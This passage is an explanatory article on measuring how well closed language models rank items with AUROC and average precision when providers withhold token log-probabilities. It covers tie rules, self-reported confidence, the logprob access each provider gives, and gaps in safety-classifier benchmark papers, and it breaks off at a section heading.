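# Ranking scores from closed language models that withhold token log-probabilities: self-reported confidence, AUROC and average precision

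## What AUROC and average precision need from a score

AUROC and average precision measure how well a classifier ranks items. A classifier here is any system that sorts items into a positive and a negative class, such as messages that break a content rule and messages that do not. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Average precision (AP) summarizes the share of positives among the top-ranked items as the cutoff moves down the ranking to include more of the positives. Both depend only on the order of the items, so they need a ranking score, which is a number for each item that determines its place in that order.

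Conventional classifiers output a score for each item. Language models output text, but they compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an evaluator who can see those probabilities can build a score from them. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface, and providers differ in which of these probabilities, if any, they return. Many evaluators therefore ask the model to state its confidence, say on a scale from 0 to 100, and rank the items by that number. This method is inexpensive and works through any interface, but it produces many ties because models tend to give the same few round numbers. Ties affect AUROC and average precision more than one might expect.

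In an invented example, a model scores ten messages awaiting moderation for the likelihood that each breaks a rule. The four that do break a rule score 95, 95, 90 and 80. The six harmless ones score 95, 80, 80, 20, 10 and 10.

### One operating point or a whole curve

Suppose the model returns only "yes" or "no", and says "yes" wherever its score would have been above 50. It flags seven messages, including all four violations and three harmless ones. Its recall, the share of positives it catches, is 4/4. Its false positive rate, the share of negatives it flags, is 3/6. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, is 4/7, or 0.571. These figures describe a single operating point. A moderator who wants a stricter filter cannot have one, because all seven flagged messages received the same answer.

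With the scores in hand, the moderator can put the threshold anywhere. Each distinct score gives one operating point:

| Flag everything scoring at least | Messages flagged | Violations among them | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 7 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
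| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) defines the ROC curve as a plot of recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, with the points joined by straight lines. AUROC is the area under this curve. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds, and AP is one way of measuring the area under it. The yes/no model supplies only the row for 80. If its answers are based on a hidden continuous quantity, that row is one point on a curve the evaluator can't see. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) makes the same argument about medical tests that report only "positive" or "negative".

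### From token probabilities to a class score

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token logprob is the natural logarithm of that probability. A logprob of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1, −0.105 to 0.90, and −2.303 to 0.10.

An evaluator who can read logprobs can ask a yes/no question and look at the first position of the reply. Exponentiating the logprobs of the two possible answers gives P(yes) and P(no), and these give a class score, a ranking score for how likely the item is to belong to the positive class:

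s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The division matters because some probability usually goes to tokens that are neither answer. If the model gives "yes" 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with 0.20 spread over other openings, then s is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) use this formula in *Know When You're Wrong* to score whether a model's own answer is correct. They retrieve the twenty most probable tokens and give "yes" or "no" a probability of zero if it is not among them. For classification tasks, they divide a label's probability by the total over all permitted labels, and report that this raised AUROC by up to 33.1% over the raw probability.

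A second recipe uses only the logprobs of the answer the model gave. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) had GPT-4o and an open Llama model predict clinical outcomes, such as whether a sepsis patient "survives" or "dies". They summed the logprobs of the tokens in the returned word, exponentiated the sum to get a probability P, and assigned 1 − P to the other outcome. The two recipes agree when the model puts nearly all its probability on the two labels, but otherwise they can order items differently. Suppose item A has 0.72 on "yes" and 0.08 on "no", and item B has 0.75 and 0.25. The first recipe ranks A above B, because A scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 and B scores 0.75. The second ranks A below B, 0.72 to 0.75, because it assigns to "no" the 0.20 that A had on neither label.

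Both recipes give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties are rare, even though Bigan and Dufour found that most of their raw values were close to 0 or 1.

### AUROC as a count over pairs

The most transparent way to compute AUROC is to take every pair of one positive and one negative item and see which scores higher. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, write it in this form, with half credit for ties:

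AUROC = (pairs where the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

The four violations and six harmless messages make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Each of the two violations at 95 scores higher than five harmless messages and ties with the sixth, which counts as half, for 5.5 points. The violation at 90 scores higher than five and lower than the one at 95, for 5 points. The violation at 80 scores higher than three, ties with two and scores lower than one, for 4 points. The total is 5.5 + 5.5 + 5 + 4 = 20, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833.

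The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 regardless of class balance. A score that is the same for every item also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

Four of the 24 pairs are ties. Counting them all against the model gives 18/24 = 0.750, and counting them all in its favor gives 22/24 = 0.917. Half credit gives the midpoint, which is also the average result of ordering tied items at random. The gap of 0.167, caused by a few repeated scores, is larger than many of the differences between models that papers report as findings.

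Reducing the scores to yes/no answers creates many more ties. Each of the four violations now scores higher than the three harmless messages that got a "no" and ties with the three that got a "yes". That is 12 wins and 12 ties, so AUROC with half credit for ties is 18/24 = 0.750, and it can now range from 0.500 to 1.000 depending on how ties are counted. Muschelli shows that, for any yes/no predictor, AUROC with half credit is the average of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), here (1 + 0.5)/2. Without credit for ties, it is their product, here 0.5. In Muschelli's example, a table of 169 records, the two conventions give 0.604 and 0.364.

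Muschelli questions whether ties should earn half credit when a score has few values. A straight line drawn through a single operating point suggests that a user could pick any trade-off along the line, when the predictor offers only one. He also constructs a four-level predictor whose AUROC is almost identical to that of a two-level one, although it gives its user more choice. For predictors that are discrete by nature, he would draw the curve in steps and give ties no credit. Gneiting and Vogel defend the straight line because a user can reach any point on it by choosing at random between the two classifiers at its ends, and because it allows a fair comparison between discrete and continuous scores. Their argument is mathematically sound, though few moderators would want to decide borderline cases at random. Half credit is a reasonable convention for measuring ranking quality, as long as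 the result isn't taken to show which thresholds are available.

Nearly all the software Muschelli tested, including several R packages and tools in Python, SAS and Stata, also returned the half-credit figure. In Stata, the *roctab* command returned this figure, but *rocreg* returned the stricter one. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) cites Muschelli for the statement that stepwise interpolation is the default in AUROC, but his survey found the reverse.

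### Average precision and its tie rules

AP walks down the ranking, and wherever recall goes up it records the precision at that point, weighted by the size of the rise. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, gives the definition as

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are precision and recall at the nth threshold. All items with the same score enter together. For the ten messages, recall rises by 0.50 at a precision of 2/3, then by 0.25 at 3/4, then by 0.25 at 4/7. The sum is 0.333 + 0.188 + 0.143 = 0.664. The rows for 20 and 10 add nothing because recall has already reached 1.

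*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) points out that the chance level of AP is about the share of positives in the data. That share is 0.4 in this example, but it would be 0.01 for a rule that one message in a hundred breaks, so an AP is hard to interpret without the positive rate. The paper therefore also reports a normalized AP, (AP − π)/(1 − π), where π is the positive rate. This is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The example's AP of 0.664 becomes 0.44 when normalized.

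Grouping tied items is only one way of treating them. Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026), in *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, rank candidate security requirements by how many runs of various language models produced them, a score that ties constantly. They list the usual remedies: report results only at the boundaries between tied groups, break ties by some arbitrary second key, simulate random orders, or calculate the average over all random orders exactly. They choose the exact average. In a tied group of t items, v of them positive, that starts at rank b with R₀ positives above it, the item at rank b + j contributes on average

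(v/t) × (R₀ + 1 + j(v − 1)/(t − 1)) / (b + j)

The first factor is the chance that this rank holds a positive, and the second is the expected precision there if it does. A group with a single item has only the j = 0 term, where the fraction with t − 1 drops out. The expected AP is the sum over all ranks divided by the number of positives. The three messages at 95 contribute 0.667, 0.500 and 0.444, the message at 90 contributes 0.750, and the three at 80 contribute 0.267, 0.222 and 0.190. The sum is 3.040, and dividing it by the four positives gives 0.760.

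So the same ten scores have an AP of 0.664 or 0.760, depending on the rule. The difference is partly a small-sample effect. If all ten messages had the same score, the grouped calculation would give exactly 0.400, while the average over random orders would give 0.529, because a lucky early positive lifts AP by more than an unlucky one lowers it. In large samples the two chance levels converge. The full set of results for the example looks like this:

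| Calculation | Ten graded scores | Yes/no at a cut of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, half credit for ties | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| AUROC, ties against / for the model | 0.750 / 0.917 | 0.500 / 1.000 |
| AP, tied items grouped | 0.664 | 0.571 |
| AP, average over random orders | 0.760 | 0.685 |
| AP, ties against / for the model | 0.622 / 0.888 | 0.430 / 1.000 |
| Area under straight lines from (0, 1) | 0.759 | 0.786 |

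The last row is suspect. It is calculated by joining the precision-recall points with straight lines, starting at recall 0 and precision 1, and with this method the model's result improves when we discard its scores and keep only its labels.

Straight lines between points are correct for the ROC curve but not for the precision-recall curve. When a user flags a random half of a tied group, recall and the false positive rate both move halfway to the next point on average, but precision follows a curve because it is a ratio. In the example's step from 90 to 80, flagging half of the three tied messages gives an average of 3.5 violations among 5.5 flagged messages, a precision of 0.636. The straight line gives 0.661 at that recall. The error is larger at the start of the curve. Flagging a random half of the group at 95 gives a precision of about 0.667, since two of the three messages are violations.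 The straight line from (0, 1) gives 0.833 there, which is higher than any use of the scores would be expected to achieve.

This matters because software tools don't agree on the right treatment. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten common tools for computing AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, in versions current in August 2023. They estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used these tools. One of their tests used a classifier that labels each of 836,148 blood cells as either belonging to a certain cell type or not, which is close to the case of a language model that answers only yes or no. The ten tools returned six different areas for this classifier, from 0.416 to 0.684. Stepwise AP generally gave the lowest values and straight-line interpolation the highest. Most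 of the tools agreed on AUROC.

The choice of tool can also change which competitor ranks first. Chen and colleagues found that one of the thirteen teams in a public competition to predict a pregnancy complication came first under three of the calculations and last under seven. They trace the disagreements to a few practices, including drawing straight lines across ties and forcing the curve to start at (0, 1). The R package PerfMeas keeps tied items in input-file order and treats their scores as distinct, so an evaluator whose file happens to list the positives first would get an inflated result without knowing it.

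The Python library scikit-learn can compute the area under the precision-recall curve with its AP function or by joining the curve's points with straight lines. Chen and colleagues criticize only the second method, which, according to the library's documentation, "can be too optimistic". The AP function also interpolated linearly before version 0.19, so results from older versions may not match newer ones. Chen and colleagues ask authors to name the tool, its version and the method it uses. For self-reported confidence, where ties are normal, "AUPRC = 0.76" is nearly uninterpretable without that information.

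### Class score and answer confidence

So far the example has assumed that the model's number refers to the positive class. Usually it does not. A model that answers "no" and adds "90% sure" is 90% sure of the "no". That number is an answer confidence, a ranking score for how likely the model's own answer is to be correct. Sun and colleagues give the conversion for a question with two possible answers. With c for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the class score s is

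s = c if the answer is "yes"
s = 1 − c if the answer is "no"

In the example, the model would have answered "no, 80" for the harmless message with a class score of 20, and "no, 90" for the two with a score of 10. An evaluator who forgets the conversion sorts these three messages by 80, 90 and 90, which ranks them up among the violations. AUROC drops from 0.833 to 0.688 and grouped AP from 0.664 to 0.558, though the model's replies have not changed. Sun and colleagues argue that some of the bad reputation of self-reported confidence comes from this confusion. That seems likely, given how easy the mistake is to make and how much it lowers both metrics here.

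The conversion assumes that the model's stated confidence in its answer is at least 0.5. A reply of "yes, 40" becomes 0.40 and ranks below "no, 55", which becomes 0.45. In Sun and colleagues' data, stated confidence was at least 0.5 in over 97% of cases.

Answer confidence is also a legitimate target, but it addresses a different question, so the positives are now the items the model got right. Xie and colleagues use AUROC this way to measure how well a confidence score separates a model's correct answers from its mistakes. In the example, the model is right about seven messages, with confidences of 95, 95, 90, 90, 90, 80 and 80, and wrong about the three harmless messages it flagged, with confidences of 95, 80 and 80. There are 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With half credit for ties, the confidence score earns 13 points out of 21, an AUROC of 0.619. Grouped AP is 0.748.

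This AP of 0.748 is higher than the class score's 0.664, but the ranking is much worse. Chance level is now 0.7, the model's accuracy, instead of 0.4, the share of violations, so the AP is barely above chance. Papers that report different targets cannot be compared, even if they use the same dataset and model. An evaluator looking for violations to remove needs a class score, while one deciding which of the model's decisions a human should check needs answer confidence.

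The change of target also reduces resolution. The example has five distinct class scores (95, 90, 80, 20 and 10) but only three confidences (95, 90 and 80), because "yes, 90" and "no, 90" have the same confidence but class scores of 90 and 10.

### What rescaling can change

A model's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 80% are positive. The ten scores in the example are badly calibrated, since they average 65.5% but only 40% of the messages are violations. Evaluators often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They group items by score, take the absolute difference between each group's average score and its share of positives, and average these differences weighted by group size. With one group per distinct score, the example has an ECE of 0.275.

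Squaring every score, so that 0.95 becomes 0.9025 and 0.80 becomes 0.64, lowers ECE to 0.188 but leaves AUROC and AP unchanged. Song and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair of items, including ties, so each pair contributes the same amount as before. AP is unchanged for the same reason, since the thresholds select the same groups of items in the same order. A model can therefore be very overconfident and still rank well, and good calibration is no evidence of good ranking. Bigan and Dufour's clinical predictions illustrate the difference between calibration and ranking. Their raw probabilities had a very poor Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and recalibration brought it level with the best of the uncalibrated conventional methods.

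The word "strictly" matters because isotonic calibration, a common method, fits a function that never decreases but may be flat in places, and each flat stretch creates new ties. Fitted to the ten messages, it would merge the scores 95 and 90, because the single message at 90 is a violation while only two of the three at 95 are. AUROC would then rise from 0.833 to 0.854, because the violation at 90 would tie with the harmless message that used to rank above it. Gneiting and Vogel explain that a fit to the same data has this effect because it replaces the ROC curve with its concave hull, the outline that results from bridging every dent. On new patients, Bigan and Dufour found that the added ties slightly lowered AUROC, and they preferred beta calibration, a smooth alternative.

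Rescaling cannot separate tied scores. Sun and colleagues note that a score with four distinct values still has at most four after calibration. In the example, any function of the score leaves the harmless message at 95 tied with the two violations at 95. Telling them apart requires more information from the model, such as the token probabilities behind its answer.

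## What the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic interfaces return

Whether an evaluator can get token log-probabilities (logprobs) depends on the provider, the model and sometimes a single setting. At the end of 2026, OpenAI's rules permit logprobs on three GPT-6 models, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which was the most capable model of that generation when it was released. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models in 2025, but users report that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them. Anthropic's compatibility interface for its Claude models ignores requests for logprobs.

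### OpenAI

OpenAI's current models are reasoning models, which write intermediate reasoning before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write, and on some models the level "none" turns the reasoning off. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove all logprob parameters from a request unless the effort is "none", along with temperature, which controls how much randomness is used in choosing each token. An evaluator who samples several answers with reasoning on therefore cannot adjust how much those answers vary.

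The rule makes access depend on which models offer "none". The release dates below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Effort "none" | Logprob parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | no | not supported |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | yes | only at "none" |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | yes | only at "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | no | not supported |
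| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | yes | only at "none" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | not stated in the changelog | not stated in the changelog |

Upgrading to a newer model can remove access to logprobs. GPT-6.1 Sol came out one week after GPT-6 Sol but lacks the "none" setting, so developers who switched to it lost logprobs. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol succeed two models that lack "none", so they probably don't return logprobs either. A test request is the quickest way to check.

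Even where the rules allow logprobs, the interface may return only some of them. Users reported tests of earlier models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One user got the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Requesting logprobs for two or more of the most probable tokens at each position caused a server error on all of these except GPT-5.1, which returned up to five. Another user later got 20 per position from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. One form of the request returned a success status but no logprobs.

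In October 2026 OpenAI also released the Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers and accepts up to 400 questions per request. It looks well suited to classifying items in bulk, but the changelog has no mention of scores for the answers.

### Google

Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Developers can request the logprob of each chosen token and of between 1 and 20 of the most probable alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In Dong's example, the model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. An illustrative output gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, so each label has a graded score even though the answer is one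 word. Dong suggests sending an item to a human when the top two logprobs are close.

Access soon became unreliable. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that, from October 24, 2025, requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash that had worked the day before returned an error. None of them had seen an announcement. One user still got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Pro by using Vertex AI instead of the simpler developer interface, and another said access had been intermittent for about a year.

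Google appears to have deliberately stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 3.X models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports getting no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash through either interface, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply in the thread, posted by late August 2026, describes this as working as intended and adds that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one agrees with J_Kvt's tests. It does not cover Gemini 4, so an evaluator using that model would need to test it directly.

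### Anthropic

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers send requests to Claude with OpenAI's software library. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob parameters as "Ignored" and the corresponding field in the response as "Always empty". Anthropic recommends replacements in its native interface for some other ignored parameters, such as the one that sets the response format, but not for logprobs.

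The layer ignores most unsupported parameters without raising an error, so an evaluation script written for one of OpenAI's models can run to completion on Claude without receiving a single logprob. If the script replaces each missing value with a neutral 0.5, every item ties and AUROC is exactly 0.5. A reader would conclude that Claude cannot rank the items, even though the script never obtained a score.

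The layer also returns only one answer per request, so an evaluator who wants to tally twenty answers to the same question has to send twenty requests.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

For most of 2023, GPT-4 and Claude returned text without logprobs, so researchers asked the models to state their confidence or used probabilities from a second model. OpenAI later made logprobs available for some models. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer says they used logprobs to score answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but had to stop after switching to GPT-5 mini. Another user replies that logprobs had not been available for any reasoning model since o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

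GPT-5 fits that pattern. The notes on earlier models in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* list effort levels for GPT-5 from "minimal" to "high", with no "none". Users who requested logprobs got an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation because, according to the same reply, the gpt-5-chat variant did not reason and did not return logprobs either.

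OpenAI then restored some access. Users could get logprobs from GPT-5.1 and its successors, and OpenAI included "none" among the effort levels of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI removed it again in GPT-6 Astra two months later. An evaluation that depends on logprobs may therefore be impossible to repeat on the same provider's next model.

Research published in 2024 showed that token log-probabilities can reveal private details of a proprietary model, such as the size of its internal layers. That may have influenced the later restrictions, but neither OpenAI's release note for GPT-6 Astra nor the forum reply about Gemini gives a reason.

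### Probabilities after reasoning

If a provider did return logprobs for a reasoning model's final answer, they would mean something different from the logprobs of an immediate answer. A token's probability depends on all the text before it, which after reasoning includes the reasoning as well as the prompt, and the reasoning usually determines the answer. If its last line concludes that a message breaks the rule, "yes" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful that conclusion was.

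The doubt lies in which line of reasoning the model happened to write. With x for the item and r for the reasoning, the overall probability that a reasoning model answers "yes" is

P(yes | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. A single run gives the evaluator only P(yes | x, r) for one r.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the conclusion that a message breaks the rule in 70% of runs for message A and 95% for message B. After either conclusion, the matching answer has a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696 for A and 0.941 for B, so B should rank higher. But if the evaluator runs each message once, both score 0.99 about two thirds of the time (0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665), and they tie.

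The evaluator could run each message many times and average the probabilities, but counting the "yes" answers would do nearly as well, giving about 0.70 and 0.94 without any logprobs. Withholding the logprob of the final answer therefore matters less for a reasoning model than for a model that answers at once.

Turning reasoning off makes the logprob informative again, but it also changes the system being evaluated. A class score from GPT-6 Luna at effort "none" ranks items by the model's judgment without reasoning. If reasoning makes the model more accurate on the task, the evaluator has to choose between graded scores from the less accurate setting and answers without graded scores from the more accurate one.

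### What a partial view costs

Interfaces that do return logprobs usually give them for only the most probable tokens at each position, often 20 out of a vocabulary of many thousands. This limit makes almost no difference for a yes/no question.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured the effect on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered math problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), then judged whether its own answer was correct. They computed the score, p(YES), with Xie and colleagues' formula at the position where the model was about to give its verdict. The score measures confidence in the answer, so correct answers are the positives.

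Because the models are open, Gulati and Wunder could compute p(YES) from the full vocabulary and again from only the top 20 tokens. They assigned 0.5 when neither verdict was in the top 20, which happened for at most 7 of 4,883 answers, and for none in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The largest change in AUROC across the six was 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. With about 233 wrong and 1,074 correct answers, there are about 250,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the change is equivalent to reversing the order of about 23 pairs.

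This is because a model that has to answer yes or no puts nearly all its probability on those two words. The result may not carry over to tasks with dozens of possible labels, where the less likely ones could fall outside the top 20. The test also simulated the cap on open models, so it did not include the server errors and missing values that users met on real interfaces.

The choice of which tokens count as a verdict had a larger effect than the cap, though still a small one. A rule that accepts any token beginning with "no" matches 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the three models, including the beginning of "not" and "November". Switching between this kind of rule and exact matching changed AUROC by up to 0.0011.

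When an interface returns only the chosen token's logprob, as GPT-5.2 did in the forum tests, a score can be too low because the model splits its probability between spellings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.38 and "No" 0.02. An evaluator who sees all three can add the two spellings and get a score of 0.98. One who sees only the chosen token gets 0.60 or 0.38, depending on which spelling the model picked, and the item would move far down the ranking for a reason unrelated to its content. Specifying the permitted spelling in the prompt should reduce the problem if the model follows the instruction.

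A more visible feature of the judges' scores is saturation, meaning that most values lie very close to 0 or 1. Bigan and Dufour saw the same in their clinical predictions. In the judge audit, between 68% and 96% of the scores were within 0.02 of an endpoint:

| Judge and dataset | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | Distinct scores | Largest tied group | AUROC from p(YES) | AUROC from the one-word verdict |
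|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 96% | 144 | 64 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 96% | 137 | 58 | 0.873 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75% | 688 | 17 | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 95% | 418 | 173 | 0.822 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 89% | 668 | 162 | 0.848 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 68% | 1,686 | 74 | 0.696 | 0.522 |

Saturated scores, which crowd near 0 or 1, are hard to read as probabilities but can still rank answers well. For example, a score of 0.9991 ranks below one of 0.9997. Exact ties were much rarer than the crowding suggests. When Gulati and Wunder selected the 5% of answers with the lowest scores for review, no more than two answers were ever tied at the cutoff.

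This only works if the evaluator keeps the scores unrounded. Rounding to two decimal places would put 96% of Gemma's GSM8K scores on six values: 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. A script that stores probabilities as whole percentages would create the same ties that make it hard to rank by self-reported confidence.

When the evaluator sees only the word "YES" or "NO", AUROC falls by between 0.145 and 0.291, more than a thousand times the effect of the top-20 limit. The drop is largest for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, from 0.873 to 0.582. Muschelli showed that the AUROC of a yes/no predictor is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If Qwen2.5 had accepted every correct answer, an AUROC of 0.582 would mean that it also said "YES" to about 84% of the wrong ones. Its p(YES) tended to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, but that difference is lost when the interface returns only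 the word.

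## Llama Guard and ChemATP: leaving the metric out or asking for a number

Evaluators who cannot get token probabilities from a closed model usually either leave the model out of the AUROC or AP comparison and report its precision and recall instead, or ask it to write a number and compute the metric from that. Meta's paper on Llama Guard, a safety classifier released in December 2023, uses the first approach. The paper on ChemATP, a December 2025 method for predicting the properties of molecules, uses the second.

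### Azure's severity levels and GPT-4's answers

Llama Guard is an open model that labels prompts and replies in a conversation as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) trained it to begin its output with the token "safe" or "unsafe", so that the probability of this first token gives a class score. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation service and with Perspective, a toxicity detector. Both return a probability for each category of harm, and they used the highest as its score.

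The paper reports no AUPRC for two other competitors, Azure AI Content Safety and GPT-4. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's content filter, returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each of four categories, and GPT-4 answered in text. Inan and colleagues call it "infeasible" to compute AP for them because neither provides a probability score. An appendix compares all five systems by precision, recall and F1, their harmonic mean.

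But AP needs only an ordering, and even a yes/no decision sorts the items into two tied groups. With P for precision, R for recall and π for the share of unsafe prompts, its grouped AP is

AP = R × P + (1 − R) × π

In the full dataset, 6,769 of 13,997 prompts are unsafe, so π is 0.484. The test set is a random quarter of the data and should have nearly the same share. The last column below applies the formula to the published precision and recall:

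| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Published AUPRC | AP from yes/no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.945 | 0.826 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | none | 0.705 |
| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | none | 0.640 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.764 | 0.581 |
| Perspective | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 0.728 | 0.557 |

GPT-4 comes second when every system has only its yes/no decisions. Its 0.705 isn't comparable with the published 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service, because the service's figure falls by 0.183 when its scores are reduced to decisions. GPT-4 might well have ranked prompts better than the moderation service if it had supplied graded scores, but we can't tell from this experiment.

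The claim of infeasibility is harder to defend for Azure. Inan and colleagues took the highest of the four category levels, tried every cutoff from 1 to 6 and kept the one with the "highest average precision for the dataset". If "average precision" has its usual meaning here, they computed AP for Azure six times, even though they call computing it infeasible. They could also have ranked the prompts directly by level, which uses all six cutoffs at once.

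Suppose, for illustration, that a stricter cutoff than the chosen one had a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.90, and that a looser one had 0.75 and 0.65. Adding these two invented points to the published one gives

AP = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.215 × 0.788 + 0.235 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.484 = 0.713

instead of 0.640. A seven-level score produces large ties, so the result would depend on the tie rule, but it would be a usable AP.

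F1 is a poor substitute here because it depends heavily on the threshold. Azure's threshold was the one that performed best on the dataset out of six, while the systems with probabilities used a fixed threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, OpenAI's moderation service caught only a quarter of the unsafe prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.652, higher than the scores of Azure, OpenAI's moderation service or Perspective.

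### Missing entries in later safety papers

*RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) has the same gap. Its results table has a dash for the AUPRC of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs, because NeMo Guardrails returned only yes or no. On 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, NeMo Guardrails had an F1 of 0.513 and OpenAI's moderation service had 0.221. But the moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.716, far above the chance level of 0.223, so its low F1 reflects the 0.5 threshold more than its ranking. Without an AUPRC for NeMo Guardrails, the two systems' rankings can't be compared.

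Evaluators sometimes leave out the metric even when they could compute it. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted a later version of Llama Guard to Taiwanese usage and compared it only with open models. They report an AUPRC of 0.970 for their model and 0.654 for the version they started from, but compare the other four models only by F1 and false positive rate. One of these, Qwen3Guard, labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Chu and colleagues turned these labels into a strict classifier, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts it as safe. The two classifiers are two points on the same curve, like two of Azure's cutoffs.

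The omission affected the most accurate systems in an October 2026 study, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). *CorrectGuard* trains or prompts models to judge whether a safety classifier's decision was correct, for services where nobody may read the users' messages. It tests the judges on each of 13 datasets, using only the other 12 for training or examples. GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labeled examples, was the most accurate judge for all three safety classifiers. Its best variants reached 0.840, 0.789 and 0.827, compared with 0.734, 0.761 and 0.762 for the best fine-tuned open model.

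The AUROC table omits GPT-5.4 because the endpoint that Faulkner and colleagues used did not return token probabilities for its verdicts, although a user on OpenAI's forum reported getting them from GPT-5.4. The table does include the fine-tuned models, whose scores come from the probabilities of the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect". GPT-5.4 is also missing from the test of abstention, in which a service accepts high-scoring decisions and sends the rest to a stronger evaluator. Faulkner and colleagues recommend their method mainly for ranking and abstention, but they did not test GPT-5.4, their most accurate judge, on either.

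The published figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-5.4's AUROC. The safety classifier Granite Guardian was wrong in 41.7% of its decisions. The most accurate GPT-5.4 variant caught 72.1% of these errors and had an overall accuracy of 0.840, which implies that it accepted about 92.5% of the correct decisions. The AUROC of a yes/no verdict is the average of those two rates, about 0.82. The best fine-tuned model, using graded scores, had an AUROC of 0.766. The estimate could be quite inaccurate because it treats averages over datasets as if they came from one pool, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-5.4 ranked badly.

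### A number inside a tag

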